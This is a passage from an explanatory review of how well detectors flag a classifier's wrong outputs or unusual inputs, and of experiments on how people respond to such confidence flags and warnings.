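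The usual measure of a detector is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen bad case ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose a model gives three right answers with confidence of 99%, 95% and 80%, and two wrong ones with 90% and 60%. The wrong answer has the lower confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

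These are some of the 2016 results for the highest softmax probability.

| Model's task | AUROC, wrong against right outputs | Unusual input | AUROC, unusual against ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97% | Random noise | 90% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 93% | Photographs of scenes | 95% |
| Film reviews | 82% | Product reviews | 95% |
| Parts of speech in news text | 96% | Blog posts | 61% |

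The detector did worst on blog posts, where the model's average confidence was 93%. Blogs are close in style to news, so the model may have labelled most of their words correctly. If it did, failing to flag the posts as unusual would do little harm.

### Turning a score into a flag

Turning a ranking into flags requires a threshold. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, describes a detector that computes a suspicion score s and flags the input if s ≥ λ, where λ is the chosen threshold. Lowering λ catches more bad outputs but also raises more false alarms.

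Suppose the suspicion scores of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width, and a check still costs 1 unit. The clinic's detector then has an AUROC of 93%, and moving its threshold changes the total cost as follows.

| Threshold | Errors flagged, of 100 | Correct outputs flagged, of 900 | Total if an error costs 2 | Total if an error costs 10 | Total if an error costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
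| High | 53 | 18 | 165 | 541 | 2,421 |
| As in the earlier example | 80 | 90 | 210 | 370 | 1,170 |
| Low | 97 | 360 | 463 | 487 | 607 |
| No flags, cheaper of following or checking everything | – | – | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With the threshold fixed, the flags seemed worthless when the penalty for an error was 2 or 50 units. They become worth using if the threshold is raised for the 2-unit penalty or lowered for the 50-unit penalty. A developer who sells one detector to many clinics should therefore let each clinic adjust the threshold to how serious an error would be there.

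At the low threshold, 360 of the 457 flags are false alarms, and people may stop taking such flags seriously (see "When do warnings stop working?").

Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass without a flag, which requires only a sample of ordinary inputs. Dietterich points out that to control how many unusual inputs pass unflagged, developers also need to know how unusual inputs score, but they lack examples of them.

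Dietterich's example is a program that sorted photographs of stream insects into 54 kinds with about 90% accuracy. The United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and nets also bring up stones, leaves and rubbish. When the threshold was set to make the two error rates equal, the detector for unknown kinds missed about 20% of them and wrongly flagged about 20% of the known ones. Dietterich considered the program unusable until someone solved this problem.

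### Measuring distance from the training data

A neural network converts an image into a long list of numbers, called features, before it computes logits. Images with similar content tend to have similar features, so another way to detect an unusual image is to measure how far its features are from those of the training images.

A common version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, set out and improved. Let φ(x) be the features of image x and μ_c the average features of the training images in class c. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. The distance from x to class c is

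d(x, c) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

The detector computes this distance for every class and flags the image if even the smallest distance is too large. The matrix Σ adjusts for normal variation. If the features are unrelated, a deviation of 3 in one feature adds 1 to the distance when that feature's variance is 9, but adds 9 when its variance is 1.

The method assumes that every class has the same bell-shaped spread of features. Müller and Hein found that this was badly wrong for some networks, where images whose list of features had a small overall length got small distances whether they were ordinary or not. The method therefore often failed to flag plain black or single-colour images. Rescaling every list of features to the same length before measuring distances improved detection across 44 networks.

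Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, used distances to look for wrong outputs instead. Their trust score divides the distance to the nearest class that the model did not choose by the distance to the class it chose. A low score suggests that the answer may be wrong. For example, if the model answers "dog" for an image 4 units from the dogs and 2 from the wolves, the score is 0.5. Their theorem links low scores to disagreement with the best possible classifier, but it does not guarantee that the score will predict errors, because even that classifier is often wrong on ambiguous images.

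### Training a second network to predict errors

A developer can also train a separate network to recognise the classifier's mistakes. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier, froze it, and then trained a second network, ConfidNet, on the classifier's features. ConfidNet learned to estimate the probability that the classifier had given to the correct class.

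If a classifier gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 35%, its highest probability is 60% whichever animal is in the picture. ConfidNet's target is the probability given to the correct class, which is 60% if the animal is a cat and 35% if it is a dog, so the target is lower when the classifier is wrong. A target above 50% always means the classifier was right, and a target below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, always means it was wrong.

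The correct class is unknown at test time, so ConfidNet has to estimate the target. Its AUROC for detecting errors was higher than the highest softmax probability's on all six combinations of network and dataset, but only by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points.

An accurate classifier makes few mistakes for ConfidNet to learn from, especially on the classifier's own training images. Corbière and colleagues tried training ConfidNet on images the classifier had not seen, but this mostly made ConfidNet worse, because the sets of unseen images were small and some contained very few errors. The change helped slightly on a 100-class task where the classifier's accuracy fell from 96% on training images to 66% on new ones.

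### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Much of this research treats detecting unusual inputs as a way to catch errors, but a model can be right about an unusual input and wrong about an ordinary one, as the digit classifier was with ordinary digits. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. It might correctly label an ape of a breed absent from its training photographs, yet mistake a familiar kind of bear for an ape.

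Someone deciding whether to follow an output needs to know whether it is wrong. If a classifier that can only answer "ape" or "bear" is given a picture of a meerkat, detecting the unusual input also detects a wrong output, because neither answer is correct. A biologist searching for new species, however, may care about unusual inputs for their own sake.

Standard tests for detecting unusual inputs reward a detector for leaving ordinary images unflagged, even when the classifier gets them wrong. Jaeger and colleagues instead tested methods from several research fields on how well they caught the classifier's errors, and found that using its highest softmax probability worked best overall.

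Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured both abilities. They tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, trained by different methods to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection. The table gives the AUROC of three detectors.

| Detector | Wrong against right outputs, ordinary images | Unusual images against ordinary ones classified correctly | Unusual images against ordinary ones classified wrongly |
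|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 85% | 91% | 68% |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 63% | 89% | 84% |
| GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network | 50% | 90% | 90% |

GRAM recognises unusual images well, but on ordinary images it does no better than chance at telling wrong outputs from right ones. It therefore would not help the clinic choose which images to check if they all showed familiar conditions. The model's highest probability often fails to separate unusual images from ordinary ones that it gets wrong. This is a problem for detecting unusual inputs, but not for a warning system, because both kinds of image should be checked.

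Distance can even do worse than chance at identifying errors. Shin and Kim tested how well detectors ranked errors on altered or naturally difficult photographs. For ViT-B/16, a widely used network, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 42%, so it tended to rank correct outputs as more suspicious than wrong ones. Müller and Hein's correction raised this only to 46%. For another network, ConvNeXt-B, both versions scored about 80%.

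### How good are detectors of unusual inputs now?

How well a model detects unusual inputs depends heavily on how much they differ from ordinary ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a detector that uses a model trained on both images and text. It separates small photographs of everyday things from handwritten digits with an AUROC of 100%. When the ordinary images come from ImageNet, its AUROC is 97% against pictures of textures and 84% against NINCO, a harder set of objects outside ImageNet's classes. With the threshold set to pass 95% of ordinary images, it misses 18% of the textures and 61% of the NINCO images.

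On NINCO, at the same kind of threshold, Müller and Hein's best combination of network and detector missed only 18.4% of the images. The choice of network matters a great deal, and a more accurate network does not always miss fewer images. Before Müller and Hein applied their correction, a network with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet missed 58.2% of the NINCO images, while one with 84.5% accuracy missed 31.3%.

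Krumpl and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more controlled comparison, in which all the networks had the same design. Detection improved as accuracy rose to the level of the standard network, then declined slightly. No detector was best for every network. A clinic that installs a more accurate model therefore needs to test its detector again.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem is more basic, because a classifier learns only the features it needs to tell its own classes apart. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on pictures of dogs. The features that distinguish a cat from a truck also fit a dog, so the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 54%. Across 14 larger models, methods based on logits or softmax probabilities missed more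 than 60% of unusual images on average when set to accept 95% of ordinary ones.

Larger models reduced the problem slowly. Even with the largest model that Li and colleagues tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, any detector using the model's features would have an error of over 5% on a hard test.

They also object that uncertainty-based methods flag ordinary photographs containing several objects, because more than one label could be right. This objection matters less for a user who wants to catch wrong outputs, since a photograph with two plausible labels may deserve a second look. Their criticism is most serious when the model confidently puts a new kind of object in a familiar class.

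For milder changes, Li and colleagues would often prefer a model that handles the input correctly to one that flags it. A scan from another hospital's machine may look different but still show a familiar disease. A popular way to improve detection is to train a classifier to be uncertain about a set of unusual images. In their experiment, this reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes. A clinic's model trained this way could be better at flagging new diseases but make more mistakes on known ones.

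### Catching confident errors

In October 2026, Shin and Kim proposed CANARY, a method for finding errors that the highest softmax probability misses. ViT-B/16 represents an image as 768 features. Near any given image, there is only one direction in which small changes to these features noticeably alter the highest probability. Small changes in the other 767 directions have almost no effect, so a typical image and an unusual one can both get 95%.

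Simply adding a distance measure helps little, because most of what it captures about the classes is already in the highest probability. CANARY therefore looks at the part of the features that the main differences between images leave unexplained:

1. It takes the training images that the classifier got right, finds the 512 directions in which their features vary most, and discards those directions. For ViT-B/16, 256 remain.
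2. In the remaining directions, it measures how far a new image lies from its 100th nearest neighbour among training images of the predicted class.
3. It compares this distance and the highest probability with those of other correctly classified images. This gives two numbers between 0 and 1: r for how typical the remaining features are, and m for how high the probability is.
4. It combines them into a score, S = w ln m + (1 − w) ln r, where a lower S is more suspicious. Shin and Kim chose the weight w separately for each network, and it ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 on the main ones.

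Suppose w is 0.9 and an image's highest probability exceeds that of 80% of correctly classified images, so m is 0.8. If its remaining features are typical (r = 0.5), S is −0.27. If they are more unusual than those of 99% of correctly classified images (r = 0.01), S drops to −0.66, about the same as for an image with m and r both at 0.52. The unusual features therefore offset much of the model's high confidence.

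CANARY matched or beat the highest probability in 382 of 385 tests on Shin and Kim's main measure, and the three losses were tiny. Its gains were also small, with average AUROC rising from 83.2% to 84.1% on the network where the highest probability worked worst, and from 85.4% to 85.5% on ViT-B/16. These averages cover all errors, so they don't show how many of the most confident errors CANARY catches.

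A detector with an AUROC of 85.4% would be much less useful to the clinic than the one in the example. If scores again follow bell curves of equal width and the detector flags 10% of correct outputs, it would catch about 58 of the 100 errors instead of 80, and the total cost would be about 570 units instead of 370. On the weaker network, CANARY's improvement would raise the number of errors caught from about 53 to 55. These tests used deliberately difficult images, so a detector might do better on a clinic's usual ones. But on images this difficult, the premise that a detector can mark most bad outputs seems barely true.

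CANARY requires no retraining and adds about 50 millionths of a second per image. Its main weakness is that it can miss errors on images that look entirely typical of the wrong class, because the remaining features then contain no sign of the error. Shin and Kim also have not proved that CANARY will never do much worse than using the highest probability.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that elaborate scores have rarely beaten simple ones at detecting errors. It also cites a comparison on medical images in which no score was best in every setting.

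### What can a detector guarantee?

*ShiftGuard* (2026) describes methods that choose a threshold so that, with high probability, the error rate among unflagged outputs stays below a set limit. For example, if a random sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs contains 10 errors, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1.7%. A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the best one needs a stricter calculation. The guarantee holds only while new inputs resemble those in the sample.

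Dietterich presents a guarantee for detecting unknown classes, but its conditions are demanding. The developer needs a clean sample containing only known classes and a second, unlabelled sample that includes some unknown ones. Suppose 10% of the inputs in the second sample come from unknown classes. If the detector flags 5% of the clean sample and 12% of the mixed one, it must be flagging (12 − 0.9 × 5)/0.1 = 75% of the inputs from unknown classes. The developer can then lower the threshold until this figure is high enough.

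The developer would need roughly 300,000 images in each sample to be 95% sure of coming within 5 percentage points of the intended detection rate. The guarantee also does not limit false alarms, and it requires a reliable estimate of how common unknown classes are. Most importantly, it covers only the kinds of unknown input that were present in the mixed sample.

Training on examples of unusual inputs has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" that contained cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, because they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Nobody can collect examples of every future input, so no detector can yet guarantee what share of a new kind of input it will catch. A clinic can measure how often its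 detector misses the rare diseases it has photographs of, but the result may not hold for a disease that nobody has photographed.

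## Do flags on doubtful outputs keep reliance appropriate?

To study how people respond to flags, researchers can script a system's errors and decide in advance which ones to flag, so they don't need a good error detector. Their experiments measure up to three outcomes: how much people say they trust the system, when they follow or override it, and how many final answers are right. A flag can improve one of these without improving the others.

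### Silent and flagged errors compared

The US Air Force Research Laboratory has run a series of experiments in which people supervise an image classifier. In one of them, *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Alarcon, Jessup and colleagues, 2024) compared two models with 130 online participants. *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models* (Meyers, Murry and colleagues, 2025) describes the task and analyses the participants' written answers. In each of ten rounds, people had 15 seconds to check 15 pictures of cats and dogs and correct any wrong labels. About three labels per round were wrong. Participants started with a $10 bonus and lost 25 cents for every picture that ended up with the wrong label.

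A green border around a picture meant the model's confidence was at least 80%, and a yellow one meant it was lower. One group worked with a model that showed high confidence whether it was right or wrong, so its errors came without warning. The other group's model showed confidence that tracked its accuracy more closely, so its yellow borders worked as flags.

People performed better with the flags. Over the rounds, they also rated the model with flags as more capable and said they were more willing to rely on it. That is a stated intention, so it is closer to trust than to reliance. The two groups did not differ in how well they felt they understood the way their model worked.

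Anyone can tell a cat from a dog, so the flags mainly saved people time. Inspecting only three pictures with yellow borders allows five seconds for each, compared with one second each for all 15. One participant wrote that they had lost bonus money and then decided to "just focus on the images with the yellow border". Another had enough time to check every picture, and flags add little when people can do that.

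In their written answers, people with the better-calibrated model more often mentioned trusting it and less often mentioned checking every picture by hand. This fits the premise that flags let people stop checking unmarked outputs. The evidence is weak, though, because Meyers and colleagues did not test whether these differences were statistically significant, and people may describe their own strategies inaccurately.

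The betting game described earlier could not separate the effect of extra errors from that of high confidence. In *Are you sure about that?*, Capiola, Harris and colleagues (2025) varied accuracy and confidence separately and had each participant work with several models. In most comparisons, people trusted the confident but inaccurate models less, performed worse with them and took longer to decide. A lack of warning therefore seems to add to the harm done by errors.

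Flags matter less when a model is accurate, because it makes few errors to flag. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) summarise the earlier Air Force results as showing that people depend on the confidence display mainly once performance drops.

### When every error carries a flag

AI safety researchers have been especially interested in flags on unusual inputs. Harris and colleagues tested whether people respond differently to these than to flags on familiar inputs. They told 130 people that a model could classify cats and dogs but no other animals. In each of five rounds, participants had 18 seconds to correct the labels on 15 pictures, five of which were wrong. The wrong labels were all on cats and dogs for one group and all on other small mammals, such as squirrels, for the second. In both groups,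 every wrong label had a yellow border, so a green border always meant the label was correct.

| | Errors on cats and dogs | Errors on unfamiliar animals |
|---|---|---|
| How clear the model's workings seemed (1–5) | 2.85 | 3.18 |
| Willingness to rely on the model (1–7) | 3.51 | 3.60 |
| Errors corrected, of 5 | 4.57 | 4.25 |
| Time taken to correct an error | 9.6 seconds | 9.1 seconds |

People found the model easier to understand when its errors were on unfamiliar animals. When its errors were on certain cats and dogs, people had to guess why, and suggested lighting, angle or breed. But the group that saw errors on unfamiliar animals was not significantly more willing to rely on the model, and corrected fewer of its errors. The evidence that this group found the model easier to understand is also modest (p = 0.039), because the researchers tested six outcomes.

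Harris and colleagues suggest that people may have become complacent because the model flagged every unfamiliar animal, and so spent less time looking for errors. They add that the difference was small and may have been due to chance. Complacency is not a very convincing explanation, because the flags caught every error in both groups. Someone who ignored all the unflagged, green-bordered pictures could still have corrected all five errors. Since people missed errors only on flagged pictures, the cause seems to be haste or disagreement with the flag, rather than too much faith in unflagged pictures.

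Complacency would do more harm if the detector missed some errors. Suppose that without flags, the clinic's staff would notice 30 of the 100 errors by glancing at each image. With flags, they check 170 images and catch 80 errors. If they also glanced at the unflagged images, they would catch about 6 of the remaining 20. If the flags make them stop glancing, the clinic misses all 20, which is still fewer than the 70 it would miss without flags.

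In this example, even if people were completely complacent, flags would be worse than no flags only if the detector caught fewer errors than people would have noticed unaided. That could happen with one kind of case even if flags help overall. For instance, a detector may rarely flag a new disease whose features closely resemble those of a familiar one, while a dermatologist who looked at the photograph might have noticed something odd. Harris and colleagues' experiment can't measure this harm because it had no unflagged errors. It also had no group without flags, so it can't show whether flags improved trust or performance.

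The participants' comments bear on another premise, that people go on trusting unmarked outputs. Some considered the model reliable because it flagged its mistakes, while others considered it unreliable for making any mistakes at all. One person realised that only the yellow-bordered labels were wrong, but wrote, "I ended up checking all the pictures anyway". Another felt that having to check every box "defeats the purpose of the algorithm". The model got a third of its labels wrong, so the number of flags may have led these people to distrust the whole system.

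Their extra checks may have been reasonable. After ten green-bordered labels that all prove correct, the chance of an error on the next one is still 1/12, or about 8%, by Laplace's rule. An uncorrected error cost 25 cents, so a glance at the next picture would save about 2 cents on average. That may well be worth a second of someone's time if they have finished with the yellow ones.

### Better and worse requests for help

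The most favourable results for flags come from Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*. They compared two versions of a classifier, both 80% accurate, that differed in how they estimated their confidence. One used its highest softmax probability. The other used a second network trained to output 1 when the classifier's label was right and 0 when wrong, a variant of the ConfidNet method described earlier.

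Participants worked through 50 images with each version. For each image, the screen showed either "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance", and participants had five seconds to decide whether to take over and type a label. They then saw the classifier's label and confidence, and rated their trust in the classifier so far.

In the first round of the experiment, with eight people, the classifier requested help when its confidence was below a threshold that started at 50%. The threshold fell by five points when someone ignored a request and rose by five points when someone took over without being asked. The table shows the averages for that round. An accuracy of 80% means that about 40 of the 50 labels were right.

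| | Softmax probability | Trained confidence network |
|---|---|---|
| Needless takeovers, of about 40 right labels | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Errors left uncorrected, of about 10 | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Final labels that were right | 90% | 95% |

Under-reliance fell from about 23% of correct labels to 10%, and over-reliance from about 48% of incorrect labels to 24%. Trust ratings were 34% higher for the version with the trained network. In a second round with eight other people, a small neural network determined when to request help, based on the person's predicted trust and the classifier's confidence. Trust was 52% higher for the better version in that round, and reliance and accuracy also improved.

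In this experiment, unlike most of the others, trust, reliance and performance all improved. People caught more errors and interfered less with correct answers, so their increased trust did not simply mean that they followed the classifier more often.

However, the study had only 16 participants, all engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories with experience of AI. The researchers also worked there and have a patent pending on the technology. They chose clear pictures of single objects, so a person who took over would nearly always know the right label. Participants also found out after every image whether the classifier had been right, which gave them an unusually good chance to learn how well its requests for help predicted errors. Both versions could request help, so the experiment compared good flags with worse ones and can't show how much either improved on having none.

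### Displays that changed little

*Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (Ingram, Moreton and colleagues, 2021) found that showing the classifier's confidence did not increase trust. The 74 participants worked through 160 images with AlexNet, an older image classifier, and could replace its label with their own. The researchers chose the images so that half the labels were wrong, and they blurred and cropped half of the images. Everyone used four versions of the screen in a random order. One version left out the classifier's confidence, and the others showed it as a percentage, as a red, yellow or green label, or as a bar chart of the five most likely labels.

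Average trust was 44.7 out of 100 without confidence information and between 45.3 and 47.5 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. People accepted between 45% and 47% of labels in every version. The bar chart added almost three seconds per image. Only 7% of people preferred the version without confidence information, even though the displays didn't help them.

Ingram and colleagues found no sign that these averages hide an improvement in telling right labels from wrong ones. The confidence displays did not change the gap in trust or in acceptance between right and wrong labels.

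One reason may be that people often didn't need help. The table shows how often they accepted the classifier's label, averaged over all four versions.

| | Label was right | Label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 87% | 7% |
| Blurred and cropped image | 60% | 31% |

People could check the label themselves when the image was clear. A warning could have helped them more when the image was blurred, but the confidence displays made no detectable difference there. Warmsley and colleagues believe this was because AlexNet's softmax probability predicted its errors poorly. That is plausible, but the experiment by Ingram and colleagues can't confirm it because they did not vary the quality of the confidence estimate.

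*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether correcting a model's confidence calibration changed people's trust and decisions. In one task, 150 people saw the predicted chance of rain on 20 days, said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, and then found out whether it had rained. In another, 175 people acted as loan officers and saw the predicted chance that each borrower would repay. The correction cut the expected calibration error from 9 percentage points to less than 1 in the rain task, and from 6 to less than 1 in the loan task. But it changed neither people's trust ratings nor how closely their decisions followed the predictions.

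This result counts against the idea that better confidence calibration is enough, but provides little evidence about flags. The researchers corrected the probabilities with isotonic regression, which does not reverse their order. A day with a higher stated chance of rain than another before the correction could not have a lower one afterwards. The correction therefore gave people almost no new information about which days were riskier. Li and Steyvers' participants likewise learned to allow for confidence that was consistently too high or too low, if they saw the outcomes.

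Nizri and colleagues also tried adjusting the probabilities to fit how people perceive them. According to prospect theory, a theory of how people weigh risks, people treat a stated probability p as if it were

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

With the researchers' value of γ = 0.71, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%, so the screen would have to show about 90% for a true chance of 79% to feel right. When the researchers adjusted the calibrated probabilities this way, people's decisions followed the predictions more closely in both tasks, but their trust ratings stayed the same.

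This doesn't show that their reliance became more appropriate, because a more extreme number may provoke a stronger response even when the prediction is wrong. The method also shows users a number other than the model's best estimate, which would be hard to defend to someone who takes the number literally.

Even a good confidence display may not improve decisions if people can't do better than the model on the cases that are hard for it. Nizri and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) in which showing confidence improved trust calibration but not the decisions that people and the model made together. Joint performance also depended on whether people had enough knowledge that the model lacked. The clinic's flags have the same limitation.

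### Confidence on the wrong answers

Inaccurate flags can do harm because people tend to believe them. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles, then saw a simulated AI's suggestion for each and could change their answers. The suggestions came with high, medium or low confidence, and half were right. The confidence was appropriate in eight puzzles (high for a right answer or low for a wrong one), inappropriate in seven (high for a wrong answer or low for a right one) and medium in the other five.

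The advice increased people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence was appropriate and by 2 points when it was not. Low confidence in correct advice was particularly harmful because this needless warning led many people to keep their own wrong answers. The odds ratio for rejecting rather than accepting correct advice was 0.54 with appropriate confidence and 6.29 with inappropriate confidence.

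This is good evidence that people notice confidence labels and act on them. But it doesn't show that the labels helped overall, since no group saw the same suggestions without them. Everyone also saw the puzzles in the same order and with the same confidence labels, so the groups of puzzles may have differed in difficulty.

People rated low-confidence suggestions as less useful than high-confidence ones, at 1.87 versus 2.48 on a four-point scale. A warning on a wrong answer is useful, but people may not consider it useful when they have to solve the puzzle themselves. A developer who relied on such ratings could remove flags that prevent errors.

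Biased confidence can also affect reliance without affecting trust. Li, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 252 people to identify which of three US cities each photograph showed. Participants answered first, saw the answer of a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their own. The AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

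The researchers helped half the people in each group recognise the bias by telling them whether the AI was underconfident, overconfident or neither, and by showing them the right answers during ten practice photographs. Nobody saw the right answers for the 30 photographs that followed. The table shows how much the AI's advice improved people's accuracy on those 30.

| AI's average confidence | Improvement without help | Improvement with help |
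|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (correct) | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Without help, most people thought the AI's confidence was about right even when it wasn't. When they had the right answer and the overconfident AI had the wrong one, they switched to the AI's answer 41% of the time, compared with 28% for the well-calibrated AI. Yet the groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly.

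With help, about three-quarters of people recognised the bias in the AI's stated confidence, but this hardly improved their results. They trusted the AI's predictions less, even though the predictions were as accurate as before. When they were wrong and the overconfident AI was right, they kept their own answer 80% of the time, compared with 73% for the well-calibrated AI. They seem to have discounted the advice as a whole instead of lowering the stated confidence by ten points.

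These findings appear to conflict with Nizri and colleagues' result that correcting a bias of 6 to 9 points made no difference. Differences in feedback may explain the conflict. Nizri and colleagues' participants saw the outcome after every prediction, so they could learn how reliable the stated probabilities were. Li and colleagues' participants received feedback on at most ten practice photographs and then had to work without it, as users of real systems often do.

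### Should a system hide its doubtful answers?

A system that flags a doubtful case can show its best guess or withhold it. Withholding it prevents people from following a wrong guess but also deprives them of a possibly useful one. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) compared these options using photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti, many of which show no animal.

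Each participant looked at 80 images on which a model was uncertain and judged whether an animal was present. For 20 of the images, participants saw a message that the model had deferred to them. For another 20 they saw only the model's prediction, for 20 they saw both, and for the remaining 20 they saw neither. The researchers had selected the images so that the model was right on half of them.

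People were more accurate when they were told that the model had deferred but were not shown its prediction. One possible reason is that the message made them look more carefully. Seeing the prediction, which was no better than chance on these images, could make them less accurate. A flag can therefore improve people's checks as well as show them where to check.

The results were less encouraging in medicine. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none. The clinicians did this for three patients without AI and then for six with it. For three of those six, the researchers had marked at least one of the AI's three predictions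 for withholding. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the marked ones.

For these conditions, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its wrong predictions. Withholding the predictions recovered part of this loss. But clinicians who saw the message failed to give needed treatment significantly more often than when no AI was involved, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Missing a treatment may harm these patients more than giving an unnecessary one.

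Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a hint that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness might also have affected the results.

Whatever the cause, the result challenges the usual way of estimating the benefit of flags. Developers often take records of how accurate people are alone and assume they will be equally accurate on the cases a system passes to them. The clinic example made a similar assumption. Bondi and colleagues found that a message can make people more accurate than they are alone, and Jabbour and colleagues found that it can change the kinds of mistakes they make.

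### Why do the results differ?

The quality of the flags probably explains part of the difference. Harris and colleagues flagged every error, and Jabbour and colleagues used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, neither of which a real detector can do. Among the experiments with real confidence estimates, Warmsley and colleagues found large improvements with a network trained to predict errors, while Ingram and colleagues found none with softmax probabilities. But the two studies also differed in the classifier's accuracy, the clarity of the images and the feedback people received.

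The form of the warning could also matter, since "I Need Assistance" suggests an action, while "62%" leaves the user to decide how much confidence is enough. However, Ingram and colleagues' red, yellow and green labels were also simple but worked no better than percentages.

Time pressure is probably another factor. The Air Force participants had about a second per picture, so it helped to know where to look. Ingram and colleagues' participants spent an average of 17 seconds on each image, long enough to judge it without help. Flags should therefore be most useful to people who can recognise errors but can't check every output.

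Trust ratings may also depend on whether people have something to compare a system with. Participants in Warmsley and colleagues' study used both versions of the classifier, and those in Capiola and colleagues' study used several models. Participants in Harris and colleagues' study used only one model, and the researchers suggest this may be why willingness to rely barely differed between their groups. The lack of a comparison can't be the whole explanation, because participants in Ingram and colleagues' study used all four displays and their trust still hardly changed.

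The experiments support the premise that people notice and act on flags, at least in short sessions with simple tasks. They also support the premise that users then catch more errors, provided that the flags are accurate and people can judge the flagged cases well. The evidence that people keep trusting unmarked outputs is more mixed. Needless takeovers fell by more than half in Warmsley and colleagues' first round, but some of Harris and colleagues' participants checked everything even though every unmarked label was correct.

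Even less evidence supports the claim that flags keep people using a system. Alarcon and colleagues found that people became more willing to rely on a model with informative confidence, but stating an intention after ten short rounds is very different from a hospital deciding to keep a diagnostic program for years.

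## When do warnings stop working?

Most experiments on flags last less than an hour, and in some, every error is flagged. People who work with a detector for months learn that some flags are false alarms and that the detector misses some errors. Both discoveries can make them use the warnings less, but in different ways.

### Acting on warnings and relying on silence

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting when a warning appears, from reliance, which is taking no precautions while no warning appears. "Reliance" more generally means following a system's output, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for Meyer's narrower sense. The clinic's staff comply when they check the flagged images, and they rely on silence when they leave the others unchecked. The Royal Majesty's officers also relied on silence when no position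 alarm sounded.

An ideal user would decide separately whether to check a flagged image and whether to leave an unflagged one alone. The first decision depends on the share of flags that are right, which is 47% at the clinic, and the second on the share of unflagged outputs that are correct, which is 98%. False alarms mainly reduce the share of flags that are right, so they should weaken compliance with flags, while missed errors should weaken reliance on unflagged outputs because they mainly reduce the share of those that are correct.

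Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. They pressed a key whenever the gauge left a permitted range, which it did in half of the 80 short trials.

One group had no help, and each of the other three had an automated aid that gave a spoken warning when it classified the gauge as out of range. One aid made no errors, another caught all 40 faults but gave 32 false alarms, and the last gave no false alarms but missed 32 faults. Both imperfect aids were therefore right on 60% of trials, and the researchers told the people using them which kind of error to expect.

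| | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a fault after a correct alert | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Agreement with correct alerts | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreement with false alarms | – | 35% | – |
| Agreement with correct silences | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreement with silences that missed a fault | – | – | 5% |

Misses did not reduce compliance, as people responded to alerts from the aid that missed faults as fast as they did to alerts from the perfect one. But they no longer relied on the absence of an alert to mean that nothing was wrong. They caught 95% of the faults the aid missed, which they could do only by watching the gauge themselves, and their tracking got worse.

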